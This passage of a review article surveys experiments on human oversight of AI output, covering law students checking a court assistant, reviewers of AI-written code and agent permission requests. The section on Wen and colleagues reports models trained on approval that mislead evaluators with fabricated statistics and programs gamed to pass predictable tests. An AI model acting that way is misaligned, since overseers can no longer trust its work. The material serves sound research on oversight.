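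The average may still hide some harm. The researchers grouped items by whether the model's main answer was right, so the group with wrong main answers includes some items where the second suggestion was right. They also read all 191 uncertain items more closely and separated out those where both suggestions were wrong. On 15 of these, the majority was right without help and wrong with it. On another 18, the majority was right with help. Accuracy on items with two wrong suggestions therefore fell with help unless the unaided majority was wrong on at least 15 of those 18. Xu and colleagues do not report that number, but it seems unlikely to be so high. Raters probably did over-rely on the model to some extent, and items where the second suggestion was useful offset this in the average.

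### Splitting the question into parts

For the other kind of help, GPT-5-mini broke each question into about nine parts, answered each part and rated its confidence in the answer. People had to answer the parts where its confidence was below 80%, about one in five, and could comment on the rest. The model then combined everything into a final answer.

Splitting a question into parts suits questions that depend on several separate facts. For example, to identify a politician who joined the BBC's council in the same year as two other events, a person can look up each date separately. On FACTS Search, splitting produced 11 right answers out of 20, compared with 9 for people without help. On QuALITY, it produced 10 out of 16 instead of 6, but the model answered almost every part itself and also scored 10 alone. On GPQA Diamond, the score fell from 6 out of 12 to 1. Many of these questions require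 weighing several technical constraints together, and sometimes the model gave confident but wrong answers to every part.

When a model split the task into smaller questions for people to answer, all 17 deception items were answered wrong, while people without help got 8 wrong. In one transcript, a tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model split this into ten questions about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. None was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so people had no chance to report it. Without the deception items, the two methods did about equally well, with 36 right answers out of 105 for splitting and 34 for people without help.

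Shi and colleagues had the model state the purpose of the review and explain how each part related to it, after which splitting no longer failed on deception tasks. On SHADE-Arena, the collective vote of people using it was right 71.7% of the time, about 11 percentage points higher than without help but equal to the model's own score. On Liar's Bench, it made almost no difference.

Parts can mislead people in other ways. One FACTS question in the follow-up asked for a Danish film director born a certain number of years after two other people. The model's final answer was right, but the three people answering the question saw only the parts. Each started from a different name that the model had filled in and arrived at a different wrong director.

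### The same help with newer models

GPT-5-mini is only one small model, and newer ones outperform it. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, got 58 of 60 Hidden Agenda items right, nine more than GPT-5-mini. Shi and colleagues therefore retested both kinds of help with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 3,957 items, chosen so that models would still make many mistakes. They showed up to three answers instead of two, in random order.

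| | Several answers (Sonnet) | Split question (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in people's accuracy, AI right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |
| People's accuracy, AI wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| People's accuracy overall | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |

This time, people with help did much worse than people without it on the items the model got wrong. The break-even formula explains why the overall results differ. Several answers would have improved overall accuracy only if Sonnet had been right on more than about 69% of items, but it was right on 65%. The break-even point for splitting was about 56%, and Gemini was right on about 63%.

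The loss looks like over-reliance in the strict sense, but the comparison is weaker than a randomised experiment. The researchers ran each condition as a separate study and have no record of assigning people at random. The help also came from models without web search, while people working alone may have searched. That could explain much of the 26-point fall with several answers on FACTS questions, but it is less likely to explain the losses on safety judgements. When asked whether a household robot should carry out a detailed but unsafe plan, people gave the right answer 89.7% of the time alone, 81.2% with several answers and 84.9% with a split question.

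Xu and colleagues noticed that people tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was right. The retest suggests that position is not the main cause. On Liar's Bench, the answers appeared in random order and nothing showed which one the model preferred. Yet when the model's preferred answer was wrong and another listed answer was right, only 11% of those who picked a listed answer chose the right one. The reasons given for the wrong answer may have been more convincing, or the same features of the transcript may have misled both the people and the model.

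## Law students reviewing court files with cited recommendations

People judging a science puzzle or a deceptive transcript often could not quickly check what the model told them. A court file contains the evidence for most answers, and the main difficulty is finding it.

In the United States, companies buy unpaid consumer debts from the original lenders and sue the people who owe them. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in 6% of debt-collection cases. If a defendant does not respond, the company can ask for a default judgment, a ruling against the defendant that may lead to wage deductions. Nobody argues the defendant's side, so court staff have to check whether the company has met the legal requirements.

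Staff at the Los Angeles court review up to 30,000 such requests a year and spend about four minutes on each. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) give these figures in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, their test of whether a language model can help. The average file has about 55 pages, some of them scanned images. The researchers worked with judges and court attorneys to sort the checks into seven requirements.

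| Requirement | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|
| Last payment date | Sworn evidence supports the stated date, and the company sued within four years of it |
| Charge-off balance | Sworn evidence supports the amount owed when the lender wrote off the debt |
| Debtor's address | Sworn evidence supports the last address the lender had |
| Chain of title | Sworn evidence shows who has bought the debt since the write-off |
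| Agreement to the debt | A contract or account statement shows that the defendant took on the debt |
| Sworn declaration | Someone who knows the records signed under penalty of perjury |
| Consistency | The company requests no more than its original complaint asked for |

Three law students independently checked each file, spending about 14 minutes on it, and their majority view set the gold labels. They apparently worked without the assistant's recommendations, since the researchers used some of their labels to develop the assistant. Of 188 files in which the court had granted judgment, 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded, and 32% had errors that the company should have corrected before judgment.

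### Finding the quotations before writing the answer

The assistant breaks each requirement into smaller questions and answers them in four steps:

1. A program converts the file to text and retrieves the 4 or 10 pages that best match the question.
2. The language model, GPT-4.1, copies out the quotations and tables it needs.
3. A program searches the file for each passage, allowing for small differences in wording and spacing. It replaces the model's copy with the file's own text and discards any passage it cannot find.
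4. The model uses the remaining passages to write a verdict, "satisfied" or "not satisfied", and a short explanation with citations.

For example, one question is whether the complaint states a last payment date. The assistant marks this as satisfied, gives the date as 12/04/2022 and shows the sentence from page 2 of the complaint that contains it. The reviewer can open that page with the sentence highlighted.

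This procedure keeps reviewers from seeing invented quotations, but the assistant can still miss a page or draw the wrong conclusion from a genuine passage.

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) introduced the approach in *Attribute First, then Generate*. When citations pointed to short passages instead of whole documents, people needed 22 seconds instead of 47 to check a summary, and 35 instead of 59 to check an answer to a question. The short passages fully supported 80% of the sentences in the summaries, compared with 89% for whole documents, often because they left out a detail right next to the quoted words. Direct quotation also helps people check citations faster. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) found that people took up to three times as long to verify cited information when answers moved further from the wording of their sources.

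### Faster and more accurate reviews

The experiment involved 66 law students who were new to this kind of review. They had 80 minutes of training, which the researchers had designed with a court attorney. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed twelve files, with up to ten minutes for each. Both groups had the same checklist and files.

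Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time, which works out to roughly 4.3 minutes per file instead of 5.8. Their confidence did not rise significantly.

| Requirement | Unaided | With assistant | Assistant alone | Fewer errors with assistant | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date | 78% | 88% | 87% | 47% | 34% |
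| Charge-off balance | 86% | 95% | 94% | 62% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% | 48% | 31% |
| Chain of title | 88% | 93% | 92% | 44% | 18% |
| Agreement to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% | 60% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% | 57% | 30% |
| Consistency | 90% | 91% | 93% | 5% | 24% |

Only the error reductions in the first three rows were statistically significant. Errors fell most for the charge-off balance, but its labels were also the least certain, with chance-corrected agreement between annotators of only 0.50.

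The results come from 204 reviews in each group, but 66 students reviewing twelve files each would have produced 792 in total, and the paper does not explain the difference. Because each student contributed several reviews, the overall gain may be less certain than its very small p-value suggests. An earlier draft, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reported a gain of 4.9 points from 217 reviews per group. The researchers later removed some files, including a few that did not belong in the sample.

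### Which mistakes the students stopped making

A reviewer can err here by missing a real defect or by rejecting something that meets the requirement. The published rates allow a rough estimate of how many errors of each kind the two groups made.

| Requirement | Reviews with a defect | Defects missed: unaided → aided | Wrongly rejected: unaided → aided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date | 32 | 3 → 1 | 42 → 23 |
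| Charge-off balance | 14 | 3 → 2 | 26 → 9 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 6 → 7 | 25 → 9 |
| Chain of title | 6 | 3 → 3 | 22 → 11 |
| Agreement to the debt | 0 | – | 10 → 4 |
| Sworn declaration | 0 | – | 7 → 3 |
| Consistency | 18 | 7 → 1 | 13 → 18 |
| All | 89 | 22 → 14 | 145 → 77 |

Students with the assistant made 76 fewer mistakes than unaided students, and wrongful rejections accounted for 68 of that difference. Unaided students may have rejected a requirement whenever they could not find the evidence in time, in which case a quotation from the right page would have solved the problem.

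The exception is consistency, where overall accuracy hardly changed, but missed defects fell from seven to one and wrongful rejections rose from 13 to 18. That trade may be a good one for a court, because a missed inconsistency can make an absent defendant pay too much, whereas a wrongful rejection usually takes up some of the company's and the court's time. The assistant might therefore protect defendants most on this requirement, even though accuracy improved least there.

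Average accuracy is a poor measure for this task because defects are rare. Someone who marked every requirement as satisfied without opening a file would have missed all 89 defects but still scored about 93.8%, almost exactly the same as the students with the assistant and better than the unaided students.

The real court was closer to accepting every request than the students were. In a random sample of requests, it rejected none on these requirements, although Worledge and colleagues found six with defects serious enough to prevent judgment. Court staff therefore make few wrongful rejections, and avoiding those accounted for most of the improvement in the experiment. Staff could benefit more from help with the defects they miss, but the experiment offers little evidence about the most serious ones. Of 11 such defects, unaided students caught about 8 and students with the assistant caught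 about 9.

### Why following some wrong verdicts did not cancel the gain

Both groups reviewed the same files, so the unaided students' answers provided a baseline for the items the assistant got wrong. Students with the assistant caught most of its wrong recommendations, but unaided students got somewhat more of those same items right, which is evidence of over-reliance in the strict sense. The difference was small for any one requirement but appeared across most of them.

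Wrong recommendations did little damage overall because they were rare. The assistant was more accurate than unaided students on every requirement, and was right on about 93% of items on average. If its wrong recommendations lowered students' accuracy by 20 percentage points, its right ones must have raised it by about 7 points to produce the overall gain of 5.3. With those effects, the recommendations would lower overall accuracy only if the assistant were right on fewer than about 73% of items.

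The raters who checked chatbot answers did best when they saw evidence but no verdict from the AI, but the AI was right on only 60.5% of the sentences they saw. Law students might have shown a similar pattern if they had reviewed only the files on which the assistant was least reliable.

The experiment can't show how much the quotations contributed, because every student with the assistant saw a verdict, an explanation and quotations together. To find out whether quotations limited over-reliance, the researchers would need another group that saw only verdicts.

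### Checking an answer instead of finding it

Theory gives good reason to expect quotations to help. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person check the answer. In their example, finding a way through a maze may take a long search, but checking a path someone has already drawn only requires following it and making sure it never crosses a wall. An explanation that merely lists what influenced an AI's decision doesn't let a person check the answer in this way.

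Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this idea with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. An AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. In small and medium mazes, people accepted about as many wrong suggestions with a highlighted path as without one. In large mazes, which were much harder to solve alone, they accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the path was highlighted. Further experiments found that explanations worked better when they were easier to follow, and that people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when accuracy paid more. Errors in the mazes were unusually easy to see, though, because every wrong path went through a wall, while a quotation that supports the wrong conclusion may look ordinary.

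The time savings in the court experiment mostly fit this account. Students saved 30% to 34% of their time on the four requirements that involved searching many pages for a particular fact. They saved only 7% on agreement to the debt, where the evidence is usually in one place, and 18% on chain of title, which needs more reasoning about how the documents fit together. Neither of these smaller savings was statistically significant. Worledge and colleagues proposed the explanation after seeing the results, so it still needs a separate test.

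Earlier legal experiments also suggest that pointing to evidence is useful. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) gave law students AI help with legal complaints. Highlighted passages cut the students' time by 30% without a measurable loss of quality, but AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) found that students given GPT-4 for a range of legal tasks worked much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently.

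Evidence helps less when people have to look it up themselves. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) showed 308 people an AI's answers to difficult factual questions, sometimes with an explanation, links to sources or both.

| Shown with the AI's answer | People's accuracy, AI right | People's accuracy, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
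| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Links alone helped most when the AI was wrong, and adding an explanation removed most of that benefit. Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them, although more careful people may also be more likely to open links. The court assistant partly avoids this problem by showing the quotation on screen, but a reviewer still has to open the file to see whether another page contradicts it.

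Quotations can show that a document exists but not that one is missing, a limit that better software can't fully remove. Fok and Weld make the same point about mazes, where a drawn path that hits a wall does not prove that there is no other way out. If the assistant reports that it found no evidence of a sale of the debt, a careful reviewer has to search the file much as an unaided one would. Students with the assistant missed as many defects in the chain of title as those without it, as one would expect if the problem was a missing document, but there were only six such defects.

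### From law students to court staff

Worledge and colleagues see signs that students and the assistant corrected each other's mistakes. Students with the assistant were about one percentage point more accurate than the assistant alone on average across the seven requirements, but slightly less accurate on consistency. The average advantage was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish complementarity. The paper also reports only the assistant's overall accuracy, not how many defects it missed, so readers cannot tell whether the students caught any of those defects.

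The time limit may have affected the comparison too. When ten minutes ran out, the website marked unfinished requirements as satisfied. About 94% of requirements were satisfied, so a blank usually counted as a right answer. If the unaided students, who were slower, left more blanks, this rule raised their accuracy but also increased their count of missed defects. Worledge and colleagues do not report the number of blanks.

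Court attorneys have handled hundreds of these cases and may need less help finding the evidence. They also have less than half the time the students were allowed, and their standard procedure does not include the explicit checklist that both groups used. Under a four-minute limit, the assistant might save less time but improve accuracy more, because reviewers without it would have to leave more of the file unread. The limit might also lead reviewers with the assistant to accept its verdicts without reading the quotations.

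The researchers plan a year-long study in the Los Angeles court to see how people use the assistant over time. Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) describes the pilot as under way but gives no results.

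## People reviewing AI-written code and the work of AI agents

The law students' assistant assessed each requirement separately and gave a quotation to check. An AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision, usually produces a finished piece of work, such as a computer program. This work isn't divided into items to confirm or reject, so the reviewer first has to think of what could be wrong.

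Some faults in AI-written code are silent defects, which leave a program running normally and passing the tests at hand. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a function that ChatGPT wrote to open files only from a folder named "/safedir". The function checks whether the file's full address begins with "/safedir". That works in ordinary use, but a file in a folder named "/safedir2" would also pass.

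Training can also make an AI's work look better than it is, as it can with chatbot answers, by rewarding mistakes that raters overlooked. By contrast, a parser's errors don't depend on what linguists tend to miss.

An unaided baseline is also harder to get, because people would have to do the whole task themselves. Most experiments instead compare two kinds of review, such as review with and without a second machine's comments.

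### Machine critiques of summaries and code

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to write critiques, short comments that each point out a flaw in a summary of one aspect of a passage. In one example, a story about a king ends by naming him as Steve from the game Minecraft. The summary described the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should also mention the video game.

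People looked for flaws in model-written summaries, ordinary human-written summaries, and summaries that humans had written to mislead. They found about 50% more flaws when they saw the model's critiques. The misleading summaries are the best test because their writers had recorded the intended flaws. People who saw critiques also found those intended flaws about 50% more often.

Assisted people took most of the flaws they reported straight from the model. They took about as many from it as unaided people found in total, and must have found only about half that many themselves. They may have searched less, or the model may have listed flaws they would have found anyway.

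McAleese and colleagues studied code rather than summaries, using CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to comment on faults in ChatGPT's programs. The reviewers were contractors from the pool that rates ChatGPT's answers. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Some started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, change or delete. Other contractors then rated the reviews without knowing who or what had written them.

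The table compares reviews of programs with natural bugs, which an earlier rater had already caught.

| | People alone | CriticGPT alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered all serious problems | Least often | More often | About as often as CriticGPT alone |
| Invented or trivial complaints | Fewest | Most | In between |
| Preferred to a review by a person alone | – | 62.8% | 60.4% |

When contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs, CriticGPT also caught substantially more bugs than people did. People working with CriticGPT did not identify a greater number of serious problems than it did alone. They mainly removed bad comments and seldom added new ones.

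OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people assisted by CriticGPT outperformed unassisted people 60% of the time. That figure is how often another contractor preferred the assisted review, not how much more accurate the review was. The post also reports that contractors sometimes made mistakes after reading about a bug that CriticGPT had invented.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater who read the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters did so for only 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of this difference comes from selection, since the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT criticised. Some raters may also have believed a false complaint.

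In the most direct test of accuracy, critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help contractors. The contractors saw one right and one wrong solution to a hard programming problem and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. The researchers had needed many attempts from ChatGPT to get solutions that were hard to tell apart, and they suspect that a single critique was not enough to expose bugs selected in this way. A critic of similar ability may therefore help reviewers least on the problems where they most need help.

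### Training on approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on people's approval makes its mistakes harder to catch. Evaluators saw work from models before and after this training.

In the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. The model had chosen one and argued for it. Most of these evaluators were teachers, writers, editors or students. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. Evaluators saw each question only once and did not know which version of the model had answered it.

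For the reading task, the researchers trained one model on the preferences of visitors to a public chatbot comparison site and another on ratings of similar arguments. They had too few human ratings for programming, so they simulated approval by rewarding the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose two because evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

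| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted: before → after | Evaluators' error rate: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming, simulated approval | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' answers were correct barely more often after training. Evaluators accepted more of the wrong answers, and a change in which questions a model got wrong can't explain the rise, because the figures cover only questions it got wrong both before and after training. On those reading questions, evaluators judged the trained models' answers less accurately than if they had tossed a coin.

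The wrong programs got past evaluators partly because the evaluators' tests were predictable. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training, wrong programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the problem's full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. Training also made wrong programs harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to depend more on tests.

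In the reading task, the models already invented evidence before training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, one model supported a wrong answer with fabricated economic statistics that convinced the evaluator.

Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the programming result. No group answered the reading questions without the model's argument, so the study can't show how many of the accepted errors were due to over-reliance in the strict sense. But it does show that training the model made the same evaluators undercorrect more.

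The models were small by current standards, and the programming result depends on ten people and a deliberately simplified simulation of approval. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, the models were right more often and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less. The incomplete reward therefore caused the problem, and a developer who can test programs thoroughly during training can avoid much of it.

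### Silent defects in an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people supervise a coding agent. Each participant used it to write six short Python functions for what looked like a gym's booking system. Two of the functions were correct, two had a silent defect and two failed visibly, for example by returning nothing.

Before handing in each function, participants had to run a set of automatic checks whose contents they could not see. They were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. Correct functions and functions with silent defects passed, but when a function had a visible failure, it failed the checks and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or ask the agent about it.

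People readily noticed the visible failures, but the study design nearly guaranteed this because they could not move on until the checks passed. They found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%).

| What the function should do | Silent defect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Add up members' charges and refunds | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 |
| Merge duplicate class tags | Ends up treating "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 |
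| Put waitlist requests in order | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 |
| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first listed reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Leaves out members who had already attended another class | 3 of 12 |
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that are back to back | 1 of 12 |

Most participants did check the agent's work. The next table follows the 71 cases through the steps that usually led to a fix.

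| Step | Cases |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without following all these steps. The most common failure was to check the work without checking anything relevant to the defect. In 23 cases, people only did things like rerun the example they had been given or tell the agent to "check" its solution. Even a sensible test of a cancelled charge would not have revealed the refund defect. A charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed it, because the total should be zero. People who produced evidence of a defect usually understood it, although in five cases they looked at a wrong result and did not notice the error.

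Participants were about as confident when they missed a defect as when they didn't, so asking them how sure they were would have revealed little about whether they had missed one. In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the function met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence on the class-times task was 4.08, although only one person in 12 fixed its defect.

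Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, averaging 4.14 for defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. They also spent 10.8 minutes on functions they fixed, compared with 5.8 on those they didn't. Finding a defect may partly explain both differences, since fixing one takes time and may make people feel thorough. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably predict whether someone would catch a defect.

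Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Nobody wrote the functions without the agent, so the experiment measures undercorrection, not over-reliance. Someone working alone might also have merged back-to-back classes. The researchers wrote the defects themselves, and because results varied widely across tasks, the 39% depends heavily on which six they chose. Two thirds of the agent's functions were faulty, far more than a useful agent would normally produce, which probably made participants more suspicious than they would be at work. On the other hand, one participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort.

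### How people react to failures

After the first three functions, participants saw how well their solutions had worked. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they recognised the defects more often. The feedback may have taught them what to look for, though practice with the tasks could have had the same effect.

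A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct function came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive because the second figure comes from only six people. Task order also differed between the groups, although a difference remained after allowing for task difficulty. Overall, participants did about as well on silent defects after a visible failure as before one.

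Errors can also change how willing people are to use a tool. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest diagrams or the most complicated ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

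| Failures seen, out of ten | Average bid |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents |

The researchers expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more, because they suggest the tool is unpredictable. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complicated ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An exploratory analysis did find the expected effect among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI and had seen five failures.

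The bids also changed little with the number of failures. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen, and who cared only about average winnings, should have bid 45, 35 or 25 cents, depending on how many failures they had seen. The actual bids fell by 6 cents across that range instead of 20, and people who had seen the tool do well bid far too little by this standard. However, participants had to write their own descriptions for the new diagrams, so they may have doubted themselves more than the tool.

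Anthis and colleagues measured people's willingness to use AI, not their ability to find its errors, but their result suggests a problem for reviewers. An agent that fails at an easy task may have unusual weaknesses, and reviewers who treat that failure like any other may not look for them.

### Why approval rates don't measure over-reliance

Coding agents often ask permission before running a command on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

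Most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands that a perfect reviewer would approve, so the 97% approval rate is not necessarily alarming. Like any acceptance rate, it also doesn't show which requests people reject. A user who rejected 30 harmless requests in 1,000 and approved every dangerous one would have the same rate. The 39% rejection rate for plans is equally hard to interpret, since people may reject a sound plan because they want something else.

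The rate also leaves out actions that people allow without looking. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission requests or chosen not to see them again for a type of command. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users automatically approve everything in about 20% of sessions, and that people give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. An approval rate can therefore change because people supervise differently, even if they judge each request as before.

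Planted errors give a much better measure of how often reviewers accept bad suggestions. At Anthropic's request, a research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no real effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Few would have typed such a command themselves, so most of this undercorrection is probably over-reliance in the causal sense.

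Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session rejected it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit may explain the drop, but people who click through requests quickly also reach 50 sooner, so the later group may include more of them. The company does not say whether it chose at random when the command appeared.

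The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and may have been less careful than they would be with their own files at risk. Anthropic published the figures to support its decision to replace most permission requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people review such requests badly. Even so, the result leaves little doubt that a person can approve many requests in a row without reading them properly.

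### Can oversight wear out the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that reviewing the work of AI agents gradually makes people worse at reviewing it. An agent produces plans, commands and results faster than anyone can study them, so people start to approve them out of habit. Because they no longer do the work themselves, they also lose the skill and project knowledge they need to spot a serious error. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, where handing more work to a system leaves its operator less prepared to step in when it fails.

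The argument also includes a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as evidence of good work, they will train agents to produce whatever tired reviewers approve, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans. Those make careful review even harder, so later approvals become even less informative. This can happen even if developers don't intend it.

The evidence is stronger for some steps in the loop than for others. The falling rejection rate in Anthropic's test fits the claim about habit, at least within a session. The work of Wen and colleagues supports the claim about training, and suggests that the loop can occur without tired reviewers, since their evaluators were trying hard. The evidence is weakest for a lasting loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues base that claim largely on self-reports and on research into other uses of automation, including a study of brain activity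 in people who wrote essays with AI. Testing it convincingly would require following people who review agents over several months and comparing them with similar people who still do the work themselves.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that people using an agent must authorise its actions while keeping track of a long plan, whereas a search engine returns pages for them to judge. They also doubt that agents will slow down long enough for people to catch up.

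Another objection is that better explanations and records of what the agent did will solve the problem. The paper partly agrees, but points out that explanations can be wrong, can anchor the reader, and require attention that a tired reviewer doesn't have. It therefore proposes that organisations plant known errors in agents' work and use the ones a reviewer misses to tell when that reviewer needs a break or more training. This would at least replace approval rates with a direct measure of undercorrection, although reviewers might learn to recognise the planted errors.

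### The case for tests and automated review

Reviewing a program can be much easier than writing it, because a correct program has to work in every case, while one failing case is enough to prove a program wrong. If a critique identifies such a case, the reviewer only has to confirm it.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI built an automated code reviewer on this principle. Unlike CriticGPT, the reviewer can look through a whole project and run the code, which helps it find more serious problems and raise fewer false alarms. It found a large share of the serious bugs that people had already confirmed, using only a small fraction of the computing power spent on writing the code.

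The developers judge a comment by its expected value to the person who reads it:

**value = chance it is right × cost of the bug − cost of checking − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm**

Suppose missing a bug would waste an hour, checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. The comment is then worth showing if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right (15 ÷ 70). If missing the bug would waste only 10 minutes, the chance would have to be above 75%. OpenAI chose a reviewer that misses some bugs over one that raises many false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time.

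Programmers change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. When OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote all of the code, the reviewer commented on 36% of the changes, and 46% of those comments led to a correction. These figures suggest that many comments are useful, but they have the same weakness as Anthropic's approval rate, because a programmer may follow a wrong comment or ignore a right one. Programmers also often let Codex make the correction too.

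The reviewer and the agent also use the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots. When the researchers gave the reviewer less computing effort, its ability to find known bugs fell more for Codex's code than for human-written code. The test could not measure undiscovered bugs, which matter most if people and the model overlook the same things.

Help with choosing tests might have prevented many of the misses in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, where people recognised the defect in 30 of the 35 cases in which they had produced evidence of it. An automated reviewer that suggested trying a charge and an equal refund would have supplied the test missing from most of the other cases. But if it had made no comment about refunds, that would have suggested that they worked correctly, just as an unmarked area on a mammogram suggests that nothing is wrong there. Trębacz and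 colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk because teams could start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

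## Which ways of presenting suggestions help, and what pooled studies show

Many of the experiments so far can't show whether people and a machine together did better than either alone, and the ones that can show this often disagree. A meta-analysis gives an average answer by combining the results of many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

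They compared people and machines working together first with people alone, and then with whichever did better on average, people alone or machines alone. They report differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. If the typical spread is 10 points, a g of 0.64 is a gap of 6.4 points.

| Combination compared with | All experiments | AI stronger alone | People stronger alone |
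|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.74 | Same comparison as below |
| The better party | −0.23 | −0.54 | +0.46 |

AI help improved people's performance whether they or the AI did better alone. The bottom row changes sign mostly because the standard changes to whichever of the two was stronger. Any improvement puts people above that standard when it is their own unassisted work, but when the AI is stronger, they can improve a great deal and still do worse than the AI alone.

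### How a team can beat people and lose to the machine

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study. Both tasks used the same type of participants, the same screen layout and an equally accurate AI.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

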